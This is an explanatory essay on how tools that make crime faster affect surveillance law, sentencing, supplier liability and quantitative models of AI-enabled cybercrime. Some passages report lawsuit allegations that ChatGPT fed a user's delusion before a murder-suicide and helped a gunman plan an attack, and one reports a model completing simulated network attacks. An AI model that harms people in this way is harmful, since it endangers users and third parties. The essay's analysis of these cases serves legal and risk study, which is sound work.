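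Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani tried to quantify this observation. They compared the cost of following a car by different methods and, as the legal blog On Appeal (2014) reports, found that GPS had made tracking about ten times cheaper than the beeper. They suggested as a rule of thumb that a technique should count as a search if it is ten times cheaper than the one before it. Few legal proposals come closer to an explicit uplift threshold, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. If the price fell by a fifth ten times in succession, tracking would cost roughly a tenth as much, but no single step would trigger the rule.

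In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to was a search. People carry their phones almost everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices, so these records reveal far more than a car's movements do. Police could also use them to look up a person's past movements cheaply, without having chosen in advance to follow that person.

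In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court extended this reasoning to investigations that start from a place. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, police obtained a geofence warrant requiring Google to hand over location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users. Officers narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google supplied the names of those three, who included Okello Chatrie.

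Six justices agreed that the police had carried out a search, but they did not declare geofence warrants illegal. The Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant met the constitutional requirements. Google has since moved these location records onto users' own devices and says it can no longer provide them in response to such warrants.

The government had argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that the Fourth Amendment applies even before an intrusion "goes too far". In the Court's leading wiretap case, obtaining just 18 minutes of recordings had counted as a search. She also doubted that judges could find a workable cut-off. Under a six-hour limit, for example, an officer might request a whole morning's data and then, after a half-hour gap, the whole afternoon's. The majority's concern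 was that police could select any few hours from a record of all of a person's movements.

After *Chatrie*, whether using a tool is a search depends on how much the tool makes accessible, and even a small use counts. This differs from a rule that counts days of tracking or dollars saved. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may end the "mosaic theory", under which many individually harmless observations can together amount to a search.

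These cases do not establish that making surveillance easier is enough to change its legal status. GPS sped up something police could already do, but in *Jones* the view that tracking itself invaded privacy appeared only in separate opinions. The phone records in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* also let police reconstruct past movements that nobody had watched at the time. Extra officers could not have done that, so the records partly enabled the surveillance as well as speeding it up. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result in *Chatrie* without relying on either effect. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains that he would have decided the case under a property theory, in which whose data it was matters much more than how easily police could get it.

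### Costs as unwritten rules

The legal scholar Harry Surden gave a general account of these changes in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). He argued that societies limit behaviour partly through the effort and expense it requires. A legislature has no reason to prohibit something that is too laborious or expensive for anyone to do often, so people can enjoy a protection that appears in no statute. If technology removes that obstacle, the protection disappears without anyone voting to abolish it. Surden wanted lawmakers to look for such protections and decide deliberately whether to replace them.

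Orin Kerr (2011) argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that when technology changes the balance between police power and personal liberty, courts try to restore it to roughly where it was. According to a passage quoted in Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine* (2020), courts generally weaken Fourth Amendment protection when evidence becomes harder to get and strengthen it when evidence becomes easier to get. For example, because a car can carry evidence away before an officer reaches a judge, courts let police search cars without a warrant if they have good reason to expect evidence inside. GPS made tracking easier, so the theory would predict stronger protection.

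Kerr's theory fits much of the language in these cases. The majority in *Chatrie* repeated the Court's earlier aim of preserving the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. But Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that the theory depends on a hypothetical "Year Zero" whose balance judges are supposed to restore. It therefore has the same problems as originalism, the view that a constitution keeps the meaning it had when people adopted it. He also argues that the theory doesn't easily explain many of the Court's decisions.

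It is also unclear whether the old balance was a good one. Slow policing protected innocent people from being watched, but it also helped robbers get away. Nobody chose the number of officers in 1983 as the correct limit on surveillance. This objection is weaker against Surden's version, in which lawmakers decide again instead of assuming that the old limit was right. Kerr's principle also leaves room for disagreement about particular tools, and Kerr filed a brief supporting the government in *Chatrie*.

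Timing is also a problem. Kerr argued that courts should wait before adjusting a rule, since a judge who acts too early may misjudge where a technology is heading. That advice is harder to follow when a tool changes every few months. The Court took 29 years to go from ruling on beepers to ruling on GPS tracking. By the time it ruled on Google's location records, Google had stopped storing them in the form the police had used.

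### Recognising a face now or later

The European Union's AI Act (2024) explicitly classifies remote biometric identification by when it happens. Suppose police use an AI system to compare the faces of people in a railway station with a list of suspects. If the system identifies people as they walk past, it is "real-time" identification. If officers run the same comparison on the recording that evening, it is "post", or later, identification, even if the cameras, software and list are identical.

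Article 5(1)(h) prohibits police from using the real-time version in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary to search for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law to permit these exceptions. Police also need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and request it within 24 hours.

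Article 6 and Annex III of the Act classify later identification as high-risk, which means it is lawful subject to conditions. Under Article 26(10), police who use it to look for a particular suspect or convicted person must seek authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. They may not use later identification in an untargeted way, without any connection to a crime or a missing person.

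The ban on real-time use has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them for these systems to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Data protection law already covers later identification.

The recitals to the Act, which explain its purposes, give reasons for treating immediacy as special. Live identification can make people feel that they are under constant surveillance and discourage them from attending protests. It also leaves little opportunity to check a result before acting on it. If the system mistakes a passenger for a wanted man, officers may stop him before anyone has checked the match properly, whereas an investigator who reviews the footage that evening has time to notice the mistake. The danger comes from losing the time to correct an error and has little to do with how many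 faces the system can process.

It is unclear whether the risk of hasty mistakes justifies treating real-time identification so differently from later identification. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines real-time identification as happening "without a significant delay", but doesn't specify how long a significant delay is. It includes short delays so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Later identification can also be more revealing, because police can choose what to look for after they know what happened. The US Supreme Court treated that ability as a reason for protection in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. The EU's rule addresses hasty mistakes well, but it offers weaker protection against police searching stored records of where everyone has been.

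### Whether using AI should increase a sentence

Criminal law usually accounts for the use of a faster tool after the harm is done, by adjusting the sentence. Italy took this approach in Law 132/2025, which took effect in October 2025. Article 26 added an aggravating circumstance to the criminal code for offences committed using AI. Aggravating circumstances of this general kind let a judge increase a sentence by up to a third.

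Besides the use of AI, the prosecution must show that the system was an "insidious means" because of its nature or the way the offender used it, that it hindered public or private defence, or that it made the consequences of the crime worse. Italian law already used the phrase "insidious means" in the code's provisions on murder, which mention poison and other insidious means. A poisoner's victim doesn't see the attack coming, and much the same could be true of someone who answers a call in a perfect imitation of her son's voice.

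The fraudster who sends 2,000 letters a day might not meet any of the conditions. His letters are as convincing as the ones he wrote by hand, so the AI system did not make them more insidious, and each victim loses the same fee. A prosecutor could argue that he made the consequences worse by reaching more people. He could answer that these are additional frauds, which the court can punish separately, rather than worse consequences of the same fraud. The wording doesn't settle which of them is right. If his AI system instead sent messages faster than a bank could block them, the argument that it hindered defence would be much stronger.

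The same Italian law is less careful about market manipulation. It raised the prison range from 1–5 years to 2–7 years when the offender uses AI, without requiring proof that the AI made the manipulation more effective. A trader who used AI to correct the grammar of a false announcement could apparently face the higher range.

The US bill H.R. 6306, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, takes this second approach to fraud. Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced it in November 2025, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. It would raise the maximum penalties for offences including mail fraud, wire fraud and bank fraud when the offender used AI. Higher maximums would not require judges to impose longer sentences. The existing maximums, 20 years in prison for mail and wire fraud and 30 for bank fraud, are already well above what most offenders receive.

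Federal judges can already take account of what AI adds to a fraud. The advisory US sentencing guidelines assign each crime an offence level, and a higher level means a longer recommended sentence. They add two levels if a fraud used "sophisticated means", which the commentary defines as especially complex or intricate conduct in carrying out or concealing the crime. Offshore accounts and shell companies are typical examples.

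This rule is hard to apply to AI. A convincing fake video once took a skilled team weeks to make, and a court might well have called it sophisticated. An offender who now produces one by typing a sentence has done nothing intricate, though the victim sees the same video. If courts look at the offender's effort, AI could make the increase harder to obtain. If they look at the result, they may apply it to anyone who uses a common app.

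The guidelines account for scale more directly. They add two levels for ten or more victims or for mass-marketing, whatever technology the offender used. They also add levels based on the money lost or the money the offender intended to take, whichever is greater. Suppose each of the fraudster's letters asks for $500. In a day, he seeks $10,000 working by hand and $1 million using the AI system. Under the loss table adopted in 2015, the first figure adds two levels and the second adds 14. His lawyer would object that he never expected all 2,000 people to pay, and a judge might accept a lower figure. But the difference in levels depends on the amount of fraud, so nobody has to decide whether his software counts as AI.

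### The case for technology-neutral law

A technology-neutral law applies to an act whatever tool the offender uses. Its supporters can argue that fraud is the same act by any means, and that AI is hard to define. Spelling checkers and spam filters use it, so a broad definition covers nearly everyone with a computer, and a narrow one soon goes out of date. A heavier penalty for using AI would also lose its purpose as the technology spreads, because if almost every fraudster uses AI, the heavier penalty becomes the usual penalty for fraud.

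A law that doesn't mention speed may still rely on crime being slow. Suppose a police force can investigate 100 frauds a year. If offenders commit 1,000, it can investigate one in ten. If AI raises the number to 10,000, it can investigate only one in a hundred. The offence and the penalty are the same, but the threat of punishment is much weaker. On this view, lawmakers who leave the law unchanged have accepted a large reduction in enforcement.

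That argument supports responding to speed more strongly than it supports longer sentences. A two-year sentence would have to become 20 years to offset a tenfold fall in the chance of investigation. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Hiring more investigators or helping banks stop payments faster would address the problem more directly.

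Lawmakers can also respond to speed without naming a technology. Under the sentencing guidelines, penalties depend partly on the number of victims and the size of their losses, and California restricts any device that raises a gun's rate of fire. The federal definition of a machine gun instead describes a mechanism in detail, regardless of how fast the gun fires. H.R. 6306 names AI and would apply whether or not AI made the fraud faster or larger. For ordinary fraud, a rule based on the extra harm is better than one that specifies a mechanism or names a technology, because it applies to the man with 2,000 letters but not to the one who only corrected his spelling.

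A rule that bases sentences on the number of victims applies only after people have been harmed, and a longer sentence does not undo that harm. Legislators therefore restrict machine guns in advance, and some recent laws on frontier AI likewise impose duties before any harm occurs. Legislators have to base these preventive rules on predictions of how much harm a faster tool will do.

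## When a supplier answers for a user's crime

A fraud victim often cannot get her money back from the fraudster, who may be abroad or have spent it. She may then seek compensation from the developer of the AI system he used. Suppose a man invents an investment firm and needs a website, a brochure and false accounts for it. He has done this before and learns nothing from the general AI assistant he uses, but it cuts the work from 40 hours to 20. A retired teacher believes the brochure and sends him $50,000. The developer's liability for her loss depends on the kind of claim she brings, and the 20 hours saved matter more in some claims than in others.

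### Making a crime easier

Criminal law requires very little help from an accomplice. The classic American case is *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge*, which the Supreme Court of Alabama decided in 1894. Four men named Skelton rode after Robert Ross, intending to kill him because of his affair with a sister of three of them. One of Ross's relatives telegraphed a warning to the town where Ross was heading. John Tally, a judge related to the Skeltons by marriage, then telegraphed the operator there, asking him not to let Ross get away. The operator saw Ross's carriage coming and put off delivering the warning. Soon afterwards the Skeltons shot Ross dead.

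Nobody could prove that the warning would have saved the victim, but the court held that the prosecution did not have to. Help that makes a crime easier is enough for liability, even if it is not a but-for cause and the crime would almost certainly have happened anyway. Tally had taken away one chance of escape. Because the case was an impeachment, he lost his office and did not go to prison, but the court applied the criminal law of aiding and abetting. Tally contributed only a short delay, so a helper who saves a criminal 20 hours can hardly argue that the saved time is too slight to count.

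The help does have to contribute something. Tally had also kept watch at his local telegraph office, but the Skeltons did not know about it, so the court held that this had neither helped nor encouraged them. It cited an earlier case in which a man who called on a mob to kill a prisoner was not an accomplice, because nobody had shown that the mob heard him. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many states have drawn on, treats even an attempt to help as enough.

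The AI assistant's contribution would easily pass Tally's test. A friend who had written the brochure because he wanted the fraud to succeed would be an accomplice, whether he had saved the man 20 hours or one.

### Why intent limits liability

Courts require a guilty state of mind before they treat someone who helped with a crime as an accomplice. Without this requirement, a fraudster's landlord and electricity company would be accomplices too. In most American courts, an accomplice must intend to help the crime succeed. In a 1938 formula that judges still quote, he must take part in it "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

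A supplier who knows about a crime but doesn't care either way is a harder case. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a man ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. A California appeals court held that this knowledge did not make him part of a conspiracy to commit a minor offence. It said a jury could infer intent if a supplier charged criminals inflated prices, sold something with no lawful use, or did an unusually large share of his business with criminals. Intent would also be easier to infer if the crime were serious.

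New York punishes some of these indifferent suppliers through a lesser offence, criminal facilitation. A person commits it if he believes he is probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, provides the means, and in fact aids a felony. The offence requires less for guilt than accomplice liability does, but it carries a much lighter penalty.

The developer in the example would be safe under all these rules if none of its staff knew about the fake investment firm. The assistant's output might show that it classified the brochure as deceptive, but courts attribute to a company what its employees and other agents know, and no settled rule treats software as an agent for this purpose. If an employee read the conversations and left the account open, a prosecutor would have evidence of knowledge but would usually still have to prove intent.

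### Video recorders and file sharing

Much of the American law on suppliers of general-purpose technology comes from copyright disputes. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) traces it to two decisions. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether the maker of the Betamax video recorder was liable for customers who used it to infringe copyrights. The Court held that a seller is not liable merely for selling a device "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax had such a use, because many owners recorded television programmes only to watch them later, which was lawful.

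*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned software that let people directly exchange files of any kind, though most of them used it to swap copyrighted music and films. The Court held that a distributor is liable for its users' infringement if it takes active steps to encourage that infringement. Grokster had, for example, marketed its software to users of Napster, a similar service.

Both products made copying much faster, but neither decision depended on how much faster. If courts treated fraud the same way, the AI developer would be protected because its assistant has many honest uses. It would lose that protection if it advertised the assistant as a quick way to write brochures for fake investments, even if the assistant saved the fraudster only an hour.

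### Knowing and substantial assistance

The teacher's most natural claim is that the developer aided and abetted the fraud. The leading modern account of civil aiding and abetting is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an antiterrorism statute that covers anyone who aids such an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money.

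The statute directed courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman had kept the books for her partner, a professional burglar. The court held her liable for a murder he committed during a burglary, although she was not there. The decision lists six factors for judging whether help is substantial: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

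Saved time is evidence of how much someone helped, and it can also affect what a plaintiff must prove about the helper's state of mind. In *Taamneh* the Court explained that judges weigh the amount of help and the state of mind together. A plaintiff needs stronger evidence that the helper knew what he was doing if the help was slight, but a court can more readily infer that he took part consciously if the help was "direct and extraordinary".

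All nine justices ruled for the companies. ISIS had used the platforms on the same terms as everyone else, and the family did not allege that anyone had used them to plan the attack. The Court criticised the appeals court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack. On that reasoning, even a large uplift doesn't by itself make the supplier an accomplice.

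In the example, the AI assistant did half the preparation, which favours the teacher on the amount of help. It also wrote the brochure, whereas the platforms in *Taamneh* only carried what others had written. But the developer dealt with the fraudster at arm's length and knew nothing about him. Halving his working time is no evidence that the developer wanted to help him, since the assistant probably saves millions of honest customers just as much time. Intent would be easier to infer if the developer had built a special version for him.

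*Taamneh* interprets a federal statute, and state courts decide what their own law on aiding fraud requires. Victims of investment fraud have often sued the fraudster's bank under that law. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court said that ordinary banking services can amount to substantial assistance if the bank actually knows that they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong. Under that rule, the 20 hours would probably be substantial enough, and the case would depend on what the developer knew.

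Knowing that some customers are criminals is rarely specific enough to make a supplier answer for their crimes. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they had taken part in unlawful gun sales (The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). A federal statute shields manufacturers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, so Mexico had to show that they had knowingly aided particular violations of the law. The Supreme Court unanimously held that it had not. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion pointed out that Mexico had not even identified the dealers who supposedly broke the law (Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, 2025). An AI developer that knows only that some unidentified users commit fraud is in a similar position.

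### *Cox v. Sony* and its limits

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had much more specific information. Over roughly two years it received 163,148 notices identifying connections used to infringe copyrights. In the period covered by the suit, it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 percent of the infringement it had identified. A jury ordered Cox to pay Sony and other music companies $1 billion.

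On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose. A plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. Ochoa (2026) concludes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected an older copyright rule that made a supplier liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

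Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting plaintiffs to two kinds of proof. She argued that the Court's earlier decisions had left room for ordinary aiding and abetting. Congress had offered internet providers protection from liability if they adopted a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and she said the majority had left them little reason to adopt one. Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* quotes an example in which a provider would face no liability for knowingly connecting a website that hosts only illegal copies.

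Sotomayor thought that knowledge can sometimes prove intent. A person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, can be liable for the shooting even if he did not want it to happen. Cox had no such certainty, because the notices identified only a connection, which might serve a family or a whole university residence, so Cox could not tell who had copied the music.

AI developers can often tell much more than Cox could. A chatbot account usually belongs to one person, and the developer may keep the entire conversation. If an employee reviewed the fake brochure and knew that the same man was preparing another, the lack of knowledge that protected Cox under Sotomayor's reasoning would largely disappear. Under the majority's rule, the developer would still not be liable in a copyright case unless it had encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it.

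That strict rule does not automatically apply to fraud or violence. Thomas relied on earlier copyright decisions and on the fact that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. The antiterrorism statute in *Taamneh* expressly imposes such liability, and state judges developed the law on aiding fraud without a statute. Negligence and product liability differ more, because they concern the supplier's own carelessness or defective product.

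The Court's reluctance to infer guilt from general knowledge and a failure to act does carry over, and it is also clear in *Taamneh* and the Mexican case. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, expects lawyers to cite *Cox* in future disputes about "errant AI actors". The Congressional Research Service notes that *Cox* will also make AI companies harder to sue when users generate infringing material. Companies may also cite *Cox* successfully in other fields, but a court could follow its general reasoning without limiting fraud victims to the same two kinds of proof.

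### Laws that do not measure the help

Legislators have made helping with some gravely dangerous activities a crime in itself. 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999, makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, intending the teaching to be used for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to teach a particular person while knowing that he intends to use the teaching that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

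The prosecution doesn't have to prove that anyone attempted an attack, or that the teaching made one quicker or more likely. In 2020 a court sentenced Jarrett Smith, a US soldier, to 30 months in prison for distributing information about explosives online. One recipient was an undercover FBI agent who was never going to use it, so that exchange provided no real uplift.

Export controls cover help even when it involves no violent crime. Under EU Regulation 2021/821, a company that knows its technical assistance with certain sensitive goods is meant for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon must notify the authorities, who can then require authorisation. Assistance includes advice and training, even by telephone. Under American rules, US persons need a licence to perform services that they know may assist certain foreign weapons programmes. Neither rule depends on how much time the recipient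 saves. The EU exempts information already in the public domain, which serves as a rough baseline, but an expert who finds and explains public information can still save someone months.

Section 842(p) would not help the teacher, because an investment fraud is not a crime of violence. It also does not reach most suppliers of general AI systems. A developer whose assistant answers the public's questions about chemistry usually does not intend for anyone to build a bomb, and does not know of a particular user who plans to. Under these laws, the prosecution does not have to prove how much the help contributed, but it must still prove knowledge or intent.

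### Negligence and defective design

Negligence requires neither, which is why it is so common in recent suits against AI developers. The plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that the failure caused her harm. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI alone faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and wrongful death by September 2026. The most prominent suits over users' crimes concern violence, not fraud.

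The largest group of lawsuits arose from a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then committed suicide. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, without telling the police. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia's government, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected that recommendation (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

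These allegations bear on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for notifying the police, that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that the company had no duty to warn anyone. American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's highest court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. One Tumbler Ridge plaintiff invoked this kind of duty, and OpenAI replied in November that it is not a licensed psychotherapist.

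OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits. It had asked in September for the case to be heard in British Columbia instead, and the judge set a hearing on that request for 17 December 2026.

A plaintiff can also claim that the AI system itself was defective, which avoids relying on a duty to warn. Under a widely used test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The teacher might propose an assistant that refuses to write brochures promising guaranteed returns. She would have to show that this design was feasible, that it would have stopped this fraudster, and that it would not obstruct too many honest users, such as a financial adviser writing a warning about such brochures.

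A design claim also requires a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a tangible product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let design claims over a chatbot go ahead after a teenager's suicide. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the parties later settled, so the question remains open in other courts.

OpenAI has made the same argument in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI also argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned. The plaintiffs amended some of their claims, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton,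 *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 25 November 2026).

An AI developer sued over a user's crime can argue that the user chose to commit it, since courts have often held that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves a guest's lock broken, for example, cannot escape liability by arguing that the burglar chose to enter. Likewise, a user's attack would not automatically break the chain if reasonable care required the developer to foresee and guard against that kind of attack.

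Plaintiffs must also prove but-for causation in most negligence cases, which gives them a reason to allege that the AI did more than save the user time. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusion that she was trying to kill him. The estate claims that the killings would not have occurred "but for" his relationship with the chatbot. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let this suit continue alongside a separate one in state court for his mother's estate. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

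The teacher would have more trouble with this element than with foreseeability. Without the assistant, the fraudster would have finished his brochure 20 hours later, and she would probably have sent him the money then. Another obstacle is that she lost only money, and courts generally limit negligence and product claims to personal injury and property damage, with limited exceptions.

A second victim might have a better argument on causation. Suppose the man spent the 20 hours he saved on another fake firm and took $50,000 from a retired nurse. If he would not otherwise have had the time, she would have kept her money without the assistant. The saved time would be central to proving causation, but she would still have to show that the developer was careless and that the law covers her financial loss.

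## How saved time turns into added harm

The retired nurse lost her $50,000 only because the fraudster spent the 20 hours he saved on a second fake firm. If he had spent them on leisure, the AI assistant would have made his life easier without adding a victim. Researchers can't track how every user spends the time saved, so they estimate the average effect across many attackers.

### Three ways to save ten weeks or three

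Expected harm is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm of a success

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, and each attempt takes 20 weeks of work. If 2 percent succeed and each success does 5 units of harm, expected harm is 100 × 0.02 × 5, or 10 units a year.

If an AI system cuts the work to 10 weeks, the attackers can make 200 attempts, and expected harm doubles to 20 units. This assumes that they put all the time they save into new attempts, that they don't run out of targets, and that each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. If they take half the saved time as leisure, they make 150 attempts and expected harm is 15 units. If they have already tried every target worth trying, expected harm stays at 10 units.

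AI help often speeds up only part of the work. Suppose planning takes 4 of the 20 weeks and the AI system cuts it to 1, so the whole attempt takes 17 weeks. Attempts rise by a factor of 20/17, to about 118, and expected harm rises to about 11.8 units. Even instant planning would raise expected harm only to 12.5 units, because the other 16 weeks of work remain. A company could therefore truthfully report a fourfold uplift in planning for a system that increases expected harm by less than a fifth. These figures again assume that attackers start the next attempt straight away, and also that faster planning doesn't produce a better plan.

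Speed can also raise each project's chance of success, because a shorter project leaves less time for police, informers or accidents to end it. Suppose each project runs a constant 5 percent risk per week of ending early. The chance that it lasts t weeks is about e^(−0.05t), which is 37 percent for 20 weeks and 61 percent for 10. Cutting the project from 20 weeks to 10 therefore raises the success rate from 2 to about 3.3 percent. If attackers also start twice as many projects, expected harm is 200 × 0.033 × 5, or about 33 units, 3.3 times the baseline.

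This result assumes that the weekly risk stays the same. Attackers who work twice as fast may leave twice as many traces in a week. If that doubles the weekly risk to 10 percent, a 10-week project has the same 37 percent chance of being completed as a 20-week project had at the original risk, and expected harm only doubles. The result also assumes that the number of projects doubles. If attackers start a new project as soon as one is stopped, many of the 20-week projects were already ending early and leaving time for others. Halving the length of a project then multiplies the number of projects started by about 1.6 and expected harm by about 2.6.

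### Adding up the routes

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same formula to cybercrime. It divides attacks into ten routes, such as phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and ransomware (locking an organisation's files and demanding payment). For each route it takes expected harm with AI, subtracts expected harm without it, and then adds up the differences:

added harm = sum over all routes of (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

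N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm a success causes. The subscript 1 marks values with AI, and 0 marks values at baseline.

For phishing, the model assumes a baseline of 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 percent succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. It then assumes that a very capable AI adds 20 percent more attempts and that 12 percent of these extra attempts succeed, costing victims another $19.2 billion.

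This calculation assumes that only the extra attempts benefit from AI. If the existing phishers also used it and their success rate rose to 12 percent, the added harm would be $35.2 billion, nearly twice as much. There is little evidence on whether AI mostly brings in new attempts or improves existing ones.

Across all ten routes, the estimated added harm from Claude Mythos Preview is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model over the internet. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a full simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 tests. But about 73 percent of the total comes from more of the high-volume, lower-skill crimes people already commit, such as phishing and email fraud. The estimate would still be $49.9 billion for a model that failed all ten attack tests.

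That finding is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose most of the inputs themselves. They took the baseline total of $500 billion a year from an outside estimate with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided that total among the ten routes, and they describe the large share for low-skill crime as a modelling choice. The increases in attempts and most of the success rates are also their own guesses. They advise against using the figures for release decisions without independent validation.

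### Stages and releases

A single success rate conceals a series of steps. An attacker who wants to take over a company's network has to get in, gain more control, move between machines and so on, and failing at any step usually ends the attack. The chance of success is then the product of the chances at each stage, where each chance assumes that the earlier stages went well. For this kind of attack, the model lists seven stages with chances between 50 and 90 percent:

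0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

The effect of AI help depends on which stage it speeds up. If an AI system made a stage with a 50 percent chance of success certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would double to about 17 percent. Doing the same for the stage with a 90 percent chance would raise the overall chance only to about 9 percent, however much time that saved.

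Some stages can be completed by any one of several routes. If one way into a network works 30 percent of the time and another, independent way works 40 percent of the time, an attacker who tries both has a 58 percent chance of getting in (1 − 0.7 × 0.6). Saved time can raise the success rate by letting an attacker who previously had time for only one route try both.

These numbers are uncertain. The seven-stage product gives 8.4 percent for this attack, but the headline total uses 60 percent, from the simulated network. Both figures are meant to estimate the same thing, and the paper describes the sevenfold difference between them as an open problem. Real networks have defenders who respond, so attacks may succeed less often there than in a simulation.

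Finally, the model multiplies the added harm by a number for how the developer releases the system, with public access set at 1:

| How the developer releases the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it over the internet | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
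| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Staff of the developer only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Some rows have a range because the multiplier depends on the attacker. A petty criminal will rarely pass a customer check, but a spy with a front company often might. The researchers give no source for any of these multipliers and present them as targets for auditors to test. Vetting customers cuts the estimated harm about 200-fold, so the guess about how well vetting works affects the result far more than any plausible estimate of the time a criminal saves.

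### Asking experts, real and simulated

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) sought better inputs from experts. It modelled nine kinds of attack, and for each it separated the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes per year. The distinction matters for speed because a faster tool might raise either number.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The team showed them hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and asked how each number in the model would change if criminals had an AI system that could do that task. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop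 and estimated everything again. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for the scenario, and the whole process could take months.

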